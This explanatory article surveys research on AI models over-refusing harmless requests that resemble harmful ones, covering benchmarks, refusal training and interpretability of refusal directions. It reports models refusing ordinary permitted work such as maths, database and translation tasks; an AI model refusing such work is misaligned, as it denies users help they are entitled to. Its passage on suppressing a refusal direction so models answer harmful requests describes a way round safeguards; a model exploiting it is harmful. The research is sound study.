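# Over-refusal of harmless tasks that share the structure of harmful ones

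## What does it mean for a harmless task to share the structure of a harmful one?

Over-refusal occurs when an AI system refuses or blocks a harmless request. Developers train AI models to refuse dangerous requests, and some also put filters around the models. Both safeguards sometimes reject harmless requests, typically those that look like harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on reducing over-refusal, defines it as the rejection of benign prompts (the text users send) that superficially resemble toxic ones.

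Two requests can be alike in several ways, some easy to miss. For example, a school might want help drafting a rule that pupils must attend every day, with exemptions for illness, religious holidays, funerals and county-level sport. It will be unclear whether some absences qualify, so the school appoints an attendance officer to decide disputed cases.

Apart from its school setting, the task consists of a rule, some exceptions, and somebody with the authority to say who falls under them. Some attempts to misuse AI systems have the same structure. The person treats the system's safety limits as the rule, claims an exception, and invokes a person or body that supposedly has the power to grant it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post by the developer of the Claude models, warns that sophisticated actors also disguise dangerous tasks by making them look like ordinary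 research.

A safeguard that reacted to the outline itself would also stop the school. Testing whether any safeguard does this requires separating the outline from everything else that two requests can have in common.

### Five features a safeguard could respond to

The simplest structure the two can share is wording. Programmers call stopping a running program "killing" its process, so "how do I kill a Python process?" is a routine programming question that has very little in common with a question about murder except the verb.

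A harmless request can share a topic with a harmful one even if the two have no striking words in common. For example, a pupil who asks why Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 raises the subject of war, and so does someone who asks for help planning an attack.

The task frame is the operation the user wants done on a piece of content, such as translating, summarising or continuing it. For example, a publisher may need a threatening line from a crime novel translated, which is a harmless task even though the line is alarming. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) tested the effect of framing with 3,725 prompts in twelve frames, from conversational replies and text continuation to picking out keywords and shuffling letters. Models refused the same text under some frames and accepted it under others. Some of those refusals are defensible, because a model that continues a harmful passage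 may produce more harmful text. The study therefore counts refusals in such open-ended frames separately from over-refusals.

A task's abstract structure is the pattern of roles and relations in it, whatever its subject. The attendance rule would share its structure with a golf club's handicap rule that allowed exceptions and left them to a committee, although the two documents would have hardly any vocabulary in common. One part of this pattern, delegated adjudication, recurs throughout this topic. It means giving a named party, human or machine, the decision on whether a rule or exemption applies to a case.

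Hazard is the harm a response could cause, taking into account how likely and severe the harm is and how much the response adds to it. How much it adds depends on uplift, meaning what the response lets a person do beyond what existing tools and sources allow. A dull technical question may carry much more hazard than a lurid one that any encyclopedia answers. Safeguards exist to limit hazard, but they might come to rely on the other four features because those are often decent clues to it.

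The clues tend to appear together, which makes it hard to separate their effects in experiments. *DeflectBench* (2026), a test of whether models will write fallacious arguments, combined 80 claims with seven framings of the request. The choice of claim made little difference, with mean refusal rates between 19.3% and 30.3%, but framing had a large effect, and refusals fell to nearly zero when the request was presented as coaching. Because each framing changed the wording, the stated purpose and the expected output all at once, the result cannot show which of these changes affected refusals.

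### Refusals by the model and blocks by a classifier

A harmless request can be wrongly refused in two places, and the first is the model itself. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. *Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Developers fine-tune the model on good and bad responses to safety-related requests, which shifts the boundary between what it answers and what it declines. The model has to learn this boundary from examples, not written rules, and it may learn to refuse requests because of harmless features that accompanied the harmful ones. These harmless features are called refusal triggers.

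Heavier safety training tends to make models refuse more harmless prompts as well as more harmful ones. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *OR-Bench*, compared 32 models and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. A value of 1 would mean that ranking the models by either refusal rate gives exactly the same order. There were a few exceptions, but most models that refused more harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones.

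The second place is a safety classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests or responses and can block them. Anthropic writes rules for what content its biology classifier covers, produces training examples from those rules, and trains a smaller AI system on the examples. When the classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, a model released in mid-2026, the request goes to a less capable model, which is called fallback. The classifier responds to topic partly by design, because the rules name fields such as virology and toxicology, and because the developer chooses how many probably harmless requests to block for safety's sake (the safety margin).

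A block can look arbitrary to the user because text they never typed can trigger it. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks also cover files, web search results and the system's stored memory. In Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice and a label showing which model answered. Developers whose software calls the model through the API get a stop reason and no answer unless they have set up a fallback.

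Studies should count model refusals and classifier blocks separately, because a single product can have a low rate of one and a high rate of the other. Anthropic reported very low rates of over-refusal for Fable 5 itself on prompts touching its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias, yet it launched the model behind a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries. The two problems also need separate fixes, since retraining the model would not have unblocked a biology student's queries and loosening the classifier does not reduce the model's own refusals.

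The mixture has already caused trouble for outside testers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Fable 5, reports that an older model, Opus 4.8, answered flagged prompts in Anthropic's apps. The company's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log entry, and testers had to search the logs to learn which model they were grading. *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate environments in text, counted provider refusals separately. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each lost about 41% of the items this way, nearly all with a notice about restricted cyber content. Scores that leave those items out can't be compared fairly with other models' scores, because they rest on different questions. Some researchers avoid the problem by running small models on their own machines. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs Prompted for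 Legal Context Refuse More* to keep outside filters from biasing their count.

Even a correctly counted block may be impossible to explain. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 choices between a sure option and a gamble. In one task, 89% of calls ended in refusal when the gamble came first, compared with 1% when the sure option came first. Both versions offered the same options, so the gap must come from something about the presentation, not from a difference in hazard. The safety filter returned a refusal code without a reason, so the testers could not investigate further.

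### How researchers measure over-refusal

Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, write the basic quantity as a fraction. If B is the set of harmless prompts and R the set of prompts that the model refuses, the rate is

|B ∩ R| / |B|

or in words, the share of harmless prompts that meet a refusal. For a safeguard in general this is the false positive rate. The difficulty lies in choosing B. Randomly sampled everyday prompts produce very few refusals, so researchers look for harmless prompts near the boundary. The resulting percentages say how a model handles hard cases, and nobody should read them as the share of ordinary requests that fail.

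*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions of ten types and 200 unsafe ones as contrasts, all written by hand. The safe types include homonyms, figures of speech, violence in video games, historical events and private details of fictional characters. Each unsafe question is a minimal edit of a safe one, so that killing a Python process becomes killing a person. Without the unsafe questions, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

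The scores from that time are now out of date. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fully refused 38% of the safe questions with its original system prompt and partly refused another 21.6%. OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partly refused 2%. Röttger and colleagues blamed what they call lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to a word like "killing" and misses the plain meaning of the sentence. This explanation is plausible, but they could not check it against the models' training data, which the developers had not published.

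To build OR-Bench, Cui and colleagues had Mixtral, a model with few safety restrictions, generate harmful prompts in ten categories such as violence, privacy and self-harm. Mixtral then rewrote each one into five versions meant to be harmless but still draw a refusal. The instructions barred fictional settings and giveaway words such as "legal" and "safe". Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several of the largest models of the day had refused.

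The vote misses some harmful prompts. Cui and colleagues calculate that if one rewrite in ten were still harmful, about 1.8% of the prompts that passed would be harmful. The share is probably higher in the hard subset, since a leftover harmful prompt is the kind that several models refuse. Some refusals counted there as over-refusals may therefore be correct.

PHTest, the set that An and colleagues built, starts from the refusing model. Their method composes a prompt q piece by piece, looking for text that maximises

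log π(q | context) + β log π(refusal | q)

where π is the probability that the model assigns to a piece of text. The first term is high when the prompt reads naturally. The second is high when the model is likely to open its reply with a stock refusal, and β sets the weight between them. Too large a β tends to yield prompts that really are harmful, so the researchers restricted its range and then labelled the results by hand. They ended up with 2,069 harmless prompts and 1,191 "controversial" ones, whose harmfulness is open to dispute or depends on an intention that nobody can see. The separate label is useful. A developer may refuse a controversial prompt as a matter of policy, while refusing a harmless one is simply a mistake.

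OverBench, from Pu and colleagues, also targets particular models, with 450,000 prompts across 25 models. For each model, the researchers trained a small stand-in model to predict its refusals and calculated which words contributed most to the prediction. Another model then wrote new, harmless prompts around the top three words. This method is meant to keep the test current, since developers can train a model on a fixed set of questions until the set is no longer informative.

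That seems to have happened to XSTest, or at least it no longer challenges current models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on three of these sets in August 2026. It counted a refusal only if two grading models from other companies agreed on it. Only Claude Opus 5 had a substantial rate of classifier blocks.

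| Test set | Prompts | Model refusals, range over six models | Opus 5: model refusals | Opus 5: classifier blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, safe questions | 250 | 0.4–2.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| PHTest, harmless | 2,027 | 1.5–5.7% | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| PHTest, controversial | 1,149 | 3.0–20.1% | 3.0% | 12.4% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 1,319 | 6.2–32.8% | 6.2% | 17.4% |

On the hard subset of OR-Bench, the classifier accounts for 73.7% of the refusals that a single overall figure would attribute to Opus 5. The grading method also affects the results. Many studies detect refusals by searching for stock phrases. Across Jordan's whole collection of prompts, that method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from the graders, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. The same method undercounted refusals by Opus 5, giving 7.0% compared with the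 graders' 11.5%. Researchers still use the older sets as a standard measure. For example, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports over-refusal as an average of XSTest and a filtered part of OR-Bench.

### Words and topics in the test sets

Every safe question in XSTest is designed to contain a word or phrase associated with danger. OverBench goes further and builds its prompts from the words that best predict a refusal. OR-Bench mainly varies the topic. Its ten categories are subjects, and each rewrite stays close to the theme of a harmful original. A high score on any of these benchmarks is good evidence that a safeguard is responding to something other than hazard, but poor evidence that it is responding to abstract structure, because the words or the topic are always present too.

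Killing a Python process and killing a person share a structure, since in both cases someone wants to end something. The two requests also share the verb "kill", so a model that refuses the Python question might be reacting to the structure or to the verb. To tell which, a tester would need a version of the question that keeps the structure but drops the alarming vocabulary, and XSTest doesn't include one.

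PHTest comes closest to testing structure. An and colleagues found that models refuse some prompts that contain no harmful words, and one of their categories is conflicting rules. In their example, a user asks how to stop a spouse from using the user's computer, and a rule about privacy conflicts with the fact that spouses share property. They attribute such refusals to models applying a safety rule in the wrong situation. Among 2024 models, larger ones did not automatically make fewer of these refusals, but they did misread words and intentions less often.

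That is suggestive, but the example involves a sensitive topic, control over a partner, which could cause a refusal by itself. Two conflicting rules are also a different pattern from a rule with exemptions and an officer who decides on them. A direct test would compare the school's request with another attendance rule of similar length and wording that has no exemptions and gives nobody the power to decide anything.

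## How does refusal training attach refusals to harmless features?

In refusal training, developers fine-tune a model by continuing its training on a small set of chosen examples. They pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers, then adjust the model's parameters to make those responses more likely. The examples don't mark which part of a harmful request makes it harmful.

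Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training minimises as

L = α Σ l(x_h, y_r; θ) + (1 − α) Σ l(x_b, y_a; θ)

The first sum runs over harmful requests x_h and their refusals y_r, and the second over harmless requests x_b and their answers y_a. The model's parameters are θ. In ordinary fine-tuning, the loss l on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the paired response, so less likely responses have a higher loss. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the refusals get.

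### Why a harmless feature comes to predict refusal

A simplified case shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the model could see only one feature of each request, such as whether it opens with "Can you help me", and had to pick a single probability p of refusing every request with that feature. If h harmful examples and b harmless ones have the feature, the loss is lowest at

p = αh / (αh + (1 − α)b)

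If 90 harmful examples and 10 harmless ones have the feature, equal weights give a refusal probability p of 0.9. If no harmless example has the feature, p is 1 for any α above zero. Giving the harmless set more weight or adding thousands of harmless examples without the feature does not lower p.

A real model sees the whole request and could learn what makes it harmful, but it gains little from doing so if a feature that is easier to learn separates the two training sets almost as well. Xue and colleagues give the example of a request for help making a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as genuine customers. Only the deception is harmful, but the refusal applies to the whole request, including the ordinary opening phrase that asks for help and the mentions of making a video and endorsing a product.

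*Discern Truth from Falsehood* describes the same process at the level of a single training step. When a model trains on a request x with a response y, the probability of y for another request x′ changes roughly in proportion to K(x′, x), which measures how similarly training on the two requests changes the model's parameters. A refusal taught on a question about "terminating" disliked people can therefore spread to a manager's question about eliminating jobs. The researchers measured K on 25 harmful prompts and 25 harmless lookalikes. It stayed high throughout training, so ordinary refusal training did not separate the two groups. For part of training, a small model refused even a question about how hurricanes form with a probability of about 10%.

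The same problem appears in models that take images as well as text. *Safety Mirage* (2025) traces some of their excessive caution to the opening words of a question, which correlate with refusal in the safety training data.

### Removing the harm and keeping the rest

Xue and colleagues tested the idea by removing the harm from harmful training requests and checking whether models still refused the harmless versions. They had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each request and rewrite the request with as few changes as possible. They kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o would answer it. For example, a request for how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents from an office became a refusal trigger about how to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely".

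GPT-4o then reworded each trigger in three ways. The mildest version changed only the phrasing and kept every object and action. The next could drop one element, and the loosest could drop any number. In the filing cabinet example, the loosest version was only a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

A version of Llama 3 refused 3.63% of the original triggers before safety training and 71.37% afterwards, with α at 0.2. Paraphrasing the triggers barely lowered the rate, to 70.56%. Dropping one element lowered it to 64.26%, and the loosest rewording to 45.38%. Llama 2, trained with a variant that puts a short agreeable opening before each refusal, refused 66.94% of the original triggers and 31.73% of the loosest versions. With α set to 1, which leaves out harmless examples altogether, Llama 3 refused every original trigger and 96.39% of the loosest versions.

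The small effect of paraphrasing suggests that exact phrasing matters less than the objects and actions in the request. This is not certain, because a paraphrase may keep the most important nouns, and the loosest versions are also vaguer. The experiment varies overall similarity, so it does not show which kind of similarity causes the refusal. Xue and colleagues found that the harmless requests a model refused were closer to the triggers in its internal representations than the harmless requests it answered.

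### 248 examples against 22,000

If the problem is that certain features are missing from the harmless set, developers can add harmless examples that have them. Xue and colleagues built 248 such examples from the triggers and compared them with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. These are the results for Llama 3:

| Test set | Before safety training | Trained with Alpaca | Trained with trigger-matched examples |
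|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems refused | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| Database queries refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| General conversation prompts refused | 5% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| Harmless lookalikes refused (JailbreakBench) | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Harmless lookalikes refused (OR-Bench, hard subset) | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| Harmful requests not refused (SorryBench) | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |

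The matched examples nearly eliminated refusals of mathematics and database work, but the model also refused fewer harmful requests. They reduced refusals much less for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and the model still refused more than half of these. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the level before safety training, but the table doesn't show this for any of its five harmless sets.

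One of the two training sets is far smaller and GPT-4o helped to write it, so its match to the triggers may not be the only reason the results differ. When the researchers built the harmless examples from the reworded triggers instead, refusals of general conversation prompts rose from 21.11% to 54.56% with one element dropped and to 60.34% with the loosest versions. This suggests that the match matters, because examples made in much the same way worked far less well once they no longer resembled the harmful requests.

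The 95.75% refusal rate for school mathematics seems specific to one training recipe. When the same model was trained on the same Alpaca data by reinforcement learning (which rewards good responses rather than supplying them), it refused no mathematics problems and 2.1% of database queries, but it still refused 98.48% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* also reports that a version of Llama 3 trained on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals answered 59% of those OR-Bench prompts, so a general harmless set does not always produce near-total refusal.

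It is also unclear why arithmetic was affected at all. Xue and colleagues attribute the large improvement on mathematics and databases to technical terms such as "inject" and "drop", which sound dangerous in safety data but are routine in code. This may be right for databases, but school arithmetic has few such words.

The models are old and small, with seven or eight billion parameters. Two of the three were "uncensored" versions, from which someone had removed the earlier safety training. The researchers also detected refusals by searching for key phrases, a method that both overcounted and undercounted refusals in Jordan's tests. The experiments are good evidence for the mechanism, but we can't infer much from them about how often it affects current commercial models.

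### The effect of a stock refusal

Each training pair consists of a request and a response, and Kim and Kim (2026) looked at the responses in *Refuse without Refusal*. A typical response has a refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", followed by a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. In the dataset they used, 1,922 of 2,163 responses had both parts.

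Kim and Kim took 256 of these examples, rewrote the responses in several ways, and fine-tuned base models (models without earlier instruction training) on each version together with 1,024 ordinary instructions. The harmful requests stayed the same, so any difference in behaviour came from the responses. The table shows the share of XSTest's safe questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered properly after each kind of training.

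| Training responses to harmful requests | Safe questions answered |
|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then rationale | 39% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 44% |
| Refusal statement only | 48% |
| One of 15 varied refusal statements, then rationale | 55% |
| Rationale with the refusal statement at the end | 60% |
| Rationale only | 71% |
| Rationale only, naming the requested action | 80% |

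Dropping the statement raised the share from 39% to 71%, and the share rose by 24 to 28 percentage points in the three other model families that Kim and Kim tested. Safety hardly changed. The Llama models in the table complied with 2% to 6% of requests on two sets of plainly harmful requests, and attempts to trick them succeeded about equally often with and without the statement.

A likely reason is that a stock refusal can follow any harmful request, so the model can predict it from any sign that a request belongs to the harmful group, even a single alarming word. To predict a sentence about the penalties for counterfeiting, by contrast, the model has to recognize that the request is about counterfeiting. The result for "Thank you for asking!" fits this account. The phrase isn't a refusal, but it opened every response to a harmful request in that version of the data, and it did almost as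 much damage as an apology. Varying the refusal statement helped, though not as much as removing it.

Kim and Kim also blanked out one word of a prompt at a time to see which word most affected the start of the reply. For the model trained on rationales alone, the most influential word carried real meaning in 78 of 79 safe questions. When the training data also included refusal statements, the most influential word carried real meaning in only 7 questions and was a risky word in 48.

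In another test, Kim and Kim added the refusal statement only to training responses whose request contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions answered fell from 88% to 72%, while the share for "steal" questions stayed at 64%. The effect was less clear for other words. The share of "money" questions answered fell from 60% to 42% when any of the other words was chosen, and to 36% when "money" was chosen. There were 50 questions per word, and the smallest effect, for "kill", was a difference of three questions.

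The length of the rationales does not explain the main result. When cut to one sentence, about as long as a refusal statement, they kept most of their advantage. The ranking also held with up to 2,048 safety examples and in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

### Training on harmless neighbours

Several other methods use harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones. They differ in what the two have in common.

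*DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) matches the words in harmful and harmless prompts given to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. In a seven-billion-parameter model, safety training raised average over-refusal from 1.67% to 48.67% with supervised examples and to 74.33% with reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the reward was close to its maximum after about 40 steps, but over-refusal kept rising until about step 100. The researchers believe the model first relied on the standard formatting around each prompt and then on sensitive words.

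Their remedy first masks each word of a harmful request to measure how much it affects the refusal. GPT-4o then writes harmless requests around the most influential words. With these examples and an extra term meant to stop the model relying on formatting, over-refusal fell to 33.67% and 31%. The new examples account for the whole reduction, since using them without the extra term gave slightly lower rates of 28% and 28.67%. Even examples built around randomly chosen words lowered over-refusal to 35.33% in the supervised case, although the model then blocked fewer harmful requests.

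In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. Training on refusals alone raised its refusal rate on the target requests from 9.47% to 84.75%. It also raised refusals of the safe questions in XSTest, which is not a test of political persuasion, from 2% to 74%, so refusals had spread well beyond the topic of the training data. Boundary-aware training instead keeps the topic the same and varies the intent.

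The researchers then generated pairs of requests on the same political subject, one manipulative and one benign. They trained the model to refuse the manipulative requests and penalised it for departing from the original model's behaviour on the benign ones. In a comparison on 1,539 separate pairs, adding the benign examples cut false refusals from 32.94% to 4.16%. It also cut refusals of the harmful requests from 91.88% to 87.72%. This is a good trade-off for many products, though perhaps not where a single harmful answer could do serious harm. The evidence comes from one topic and mostly from one model.

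The source of the harmless answers may also matter. López-Ávila and colleagues replaced answers from an outside dataset with answers that Qwen3-8B wrote itself and a checking model approved. Refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, while unsafe responses rose modestly. The two sets of answers differed in both source and checking, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* adds a stage called contrastive refinement before ordinary refusal training. This stage uses 250 safe questions from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts to train the middle of the network, with the later layers frozen, to represent prompts from the same group as similar and prompts from different groups as dissimilar. The aim is to lower K between harmful requests and their harmless lookalikes, so that a refusal learned on one has less effect on the other.

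On OR-Bench, the share of harmless prompts answered rose from 34% to 71% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 59% to 85% for Llama 3 8B, while safety scores fell by one or two percentage points. Adding the same 250 questions to the ordinary training data gave only 53% and 59%, respectively, so the order of training seems to matter as well as the examples. However, a model used as a judge picked the refined models' answers over the ordinary models' only about 46% of the time. The researchers also counted refusals with a word filter, and the gains on XSTest mean little because they had trained the models on its questions.

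### Grammatical form and discourse pattern

All these methods match words, topics or whole requests. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing form by itself in *Mood Matters*. They took 100 harmless prompts, each related to a harmful one, and had a language model rewrite them in different grammatical forms with the same meaning. Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google, refused 25 of them as commands, 30 as statements and 8 as conditionals. The subject stayed the same, so most of the difference probably comes from the grammar, although a rewrite can also make a request sound more tentative.

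Three other models refused at most 1% of commands that were plainly everyday requests, so grammatical form alone did not cause refusals. It seems to make a difference only when a request already looks somewhat dangerous.

Klerings and colleagues blame the training data. In three open collections, between 59% and 87% of the prompts they classified ended in a command rather than a question. But commands were also common among the harmless examples, and a feature common in both sets should not predict refusal, so the simple counting argument does not fit well. The researchers suggest that models learn to refuse prompts in the forms they see most often. That would explain the refusal of commands better than that of statements, which models refused even more often.

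Refusals can therefore attach to harmless form as well as to alarming words. This includes the discourse pattern, or how a request is put together, since the triggers Xue and colleagues extracted keep phrases such as an appeal for help. But the triggers also keep the objects and actions of the harmful request, so the effect of the pattern alone is unknown.

None of these experiments separately tests whether a rule, an exemption or a person who decides who qualifies triggers refusals. By the counting argument, that structure could become a trigger if it were common in the harmful examples and rare in the harmless ones. The researchers did not count how often it occurs in either set.

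## Does a model represent danger separately from the kind of task?

A model that refuses a harmless request may have mistaken it for a dangerous one, or it may have registered that the request was harmless and refused anyway because of a refusal trigger or the way the task was framed. The user sees the same reply in both cases. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a paper on tests with encoded prompts, notes that refusal rates cannot distinguish these faults, even though they need opposite remedies. A model that misjudges harm needs better safety data, while one that judges harm correctly but still refuses needs a repair to the link between its judgment and its decision to refuse.

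Researchers have therefore looked inside open models. In small ones, they find a signal for harm that is partly separate from the signal for refusing. They also find that the kind of task is the most prominent feature of the models' middle layers, but it is much less clear that this feature causes the refusals.

### Directions in a model's activations

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it has a list of numbers called activations for every token (4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B). We can treat each list as the coordinates of a point. Requests with something in common often have points that are close together, and a consistent difference between two groups of points gives a direction.

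The usual way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another:

r = (1/|H|) Σ x(t) − (1/|B|) Σ x(t)

Here H is a set of harmful requests, B is a set of harmless ones, and x(t) is the activations for request t at a chosen layer and token. The first sum runs over H and the second over B. If the activations had only two numbers, and their averages were (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones, r would be (2, 0), because the averages differ only in the first number.

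In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this formula to 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. When they added the resulting direction to the activations while the models read ordinary requests, the models began refusing. One declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When they suppressed the direction, the models began answering harmful requests. The researchers concluded that a single direction controls refusal, and much later work builds on this result.

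The models in this experiment refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so the direction r could represent danger, refusal or anything else that differed between the two sets.

One possibility is that the refusal direction tracks grammar rather than danger. A forum post, *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger*, reports that a direction built from phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course" separated commands from statements about eight times as strongly as it separated harmful from neutral content. This evidence is weak because the post used only 20 sets of sentences, and its home-made measure usually scored the neutral sentence higher than the harmful one, so the measure may not capture refusal at all.

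### Harmfulness and refusal at two points in the prompt

To separate danger from refusal, researchers need cases where the model refuses a harmless request or answers a harmful one. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) sorted requests into four groups by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn.

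At the end of the instruction, the model's representations of harmless requests it refused were closer to those of harmless requests it answered than to those of harmful requests it refused. By the end of the prompt, they were closer to those of the refused harmful requests. Representations of harmful requests that the model answered shifted from being closer to the refused harmful requests to being closer to the answered harmless ones. This suggests that a model can refuse a request that it does not represent as harmful.

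Alternatively, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the later activations might still encode harmfulness, and the model might have misjudged the request by then. To test this, they computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only around 0.1, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles.

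Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request made the models refuse it, so the researchers needed a different test to distinguish the two. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake and asked whether this could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. The model answered "No". It changed its answer to "Certainly" when they added the harmfulness direction, but generally still answered "No" when they added the refusal direction.

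The second result is less informative than it looks, because "No" is the correct answer for a cake but also the sort of word that a push towards refusing would produce. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader questioned whether answering "No" counts as refusing, and one of the researchers replied that the direction may work at a shallow level, by directly eliciting the words of a refusal.

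In an example from Zhao and colleagues' slides, the model was asked whether a request to make a bomb could cause harm. It answered "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". A direction that made requests seem more dangerous would not cause that change. The two directions therefore have different effects, even if the refusal direction is little more than a tendency to produce certain words.

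Zhao and colleagues also built a detector from the harmfulness signal, and it was particularly good at recognising harmless requests that the model had refused. The model apparently already contained the information needed to judge those requests correctly. Training might then tie refusal more closely to the harmfulness signal. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions, though mainly to resist attacks.

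Results that depend on how well two groups of prompts separate should be treated with caution. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, a series of experiments on an open model at different stages of training, found that harmful and harmless prompts were already highly separable before any training. An untrained model has no notion of harm, so this separation must come from differences between the datasets, such as vocabulary. Experiments that change the activations and observe the model's behaviour are less prone to this problem. In the same series, directions taken from late in pretraining had a modest effect on the finished model, while those taken after later training had a much stronger effect. The later training may have strengthened the connection between the harmfulness signal and the model's behaviour.

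### Harm signals that depend on the subject

Zhao and colleagues noticed that the harmfulness direction varied between kinds of risk, while the refusal direction was more consistent. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined this variation in three models with seven to nine billion parameters. They wrote pairs of requests that matched in topic and sentence form but differed in intent. In one pair, both requests asked for a plan for a hidden indoor growing operation, one for illegal cannabis and the other for heirloom tomatoes.

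Each of 11 risk categories had 100 pairs, and another 100 drew on all the categories. The researchers kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one. The models could therefore tell many near-identical requests apart, but the experiment does not measure how often they failed.

Subtracting averages gave a harm direction v for each category and a general one for the mixed set. The researchers then removed the general part from each category's direction:

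residual = v − (v · u) u

where u is the general direction scaled to length 1. The residual is what distinguishes harm in that category from harm in general. If it carried only the subject matter, adding it to a harmless request should not make the request seem harmful.

The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models, while those for fraud, malware and financial advice had little or no effect. The ranking of the categories was very similar across models, with rank correlations from 0.89 to 0.97. Part of what these models represent as danger is therefore specific to particular subjects, and no single scale of harm captures all of it.

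A model that said a request could cause harm usually refused it too, but not always. In Qwen2.5 7B, adding the residual for hate and harassment raised the share of harmless requests that the model called harmful by 60.6 percentage points, yet the model refused only 1.0% of them. With the residual for illegal activity, the share rose by only 5.1 points, but the model refused 7.1%. Park and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so the refusal figures are approximate, but detection errors are unlikely to explain so large a gap for hate and harassment.

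### Refusal rates in twelve task frames

Unlike the work above, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* varies the operation that the user asks for, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers inserted pieces of text into fixed instructions, such as one to translate a sentence into Hindi. They counted any refusal of a harmless task as an over-refusal, even when the text was alarming, as in a request to label the sentence "How to kill a person?" as positive, negative or neutral.

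| Task frame | Prompts | Over-refusals | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 49 | 18 | 36.7% |
| Sentiment analysis | 47 | 13 | 27.7% |
| Picking out keywords | 645 | 155 | 24.0% |
| Conversational reply | 186 | 17 | 9.1% |
| Drafting a message | 186 | 12 | 6.5% |
| Continuing a text | 186 | 11 | 5.9% |
| Labelling parts of speech | 186 | 3 | 1.6% |
| Shuffling characters | 186 | 3 | 1.6% |
| Shuffling words | 186 | 1 | 0.5% |
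| Decryption | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 30 | 0 | 0% |

The twelfth frame, rephrasing, has no rate because the researchers treated it as a potentially harmful task.

The spread is wide, but the frames differ in more than the task. Translation and sentiment analysis used ordinary instructions and the safe questions from XSTest, which contain alarming words, while decryption and question answering used custom material. A cipher also hides any alarming words in the text. With only 49 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for translation runs from about 25% to 51%, so its lead over sentiment analysis could be due to chance.

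It is fairer to compare only the six frames with 186 prompts each, since the equal counts suggest that they share the same texts. Their refusal rates range from 0.5% to 9.1%, which is a much narrower range, but the difference between 1 refusal and 17 is still too large to attribute to chance.

In the model's middle layers, activations for the requests clustered by task. A common measure of clustering runs from −1 to 1, with higher values for tighter and better separated groups. It reached 0.45 for tasks at layer 12. For refused versus answered requests within a task, it peaked at only 0.17, in a later layer. Harmless requests that the model refused, such as translations, lay inside the cluster for their task and not with the harmful requests it refused.

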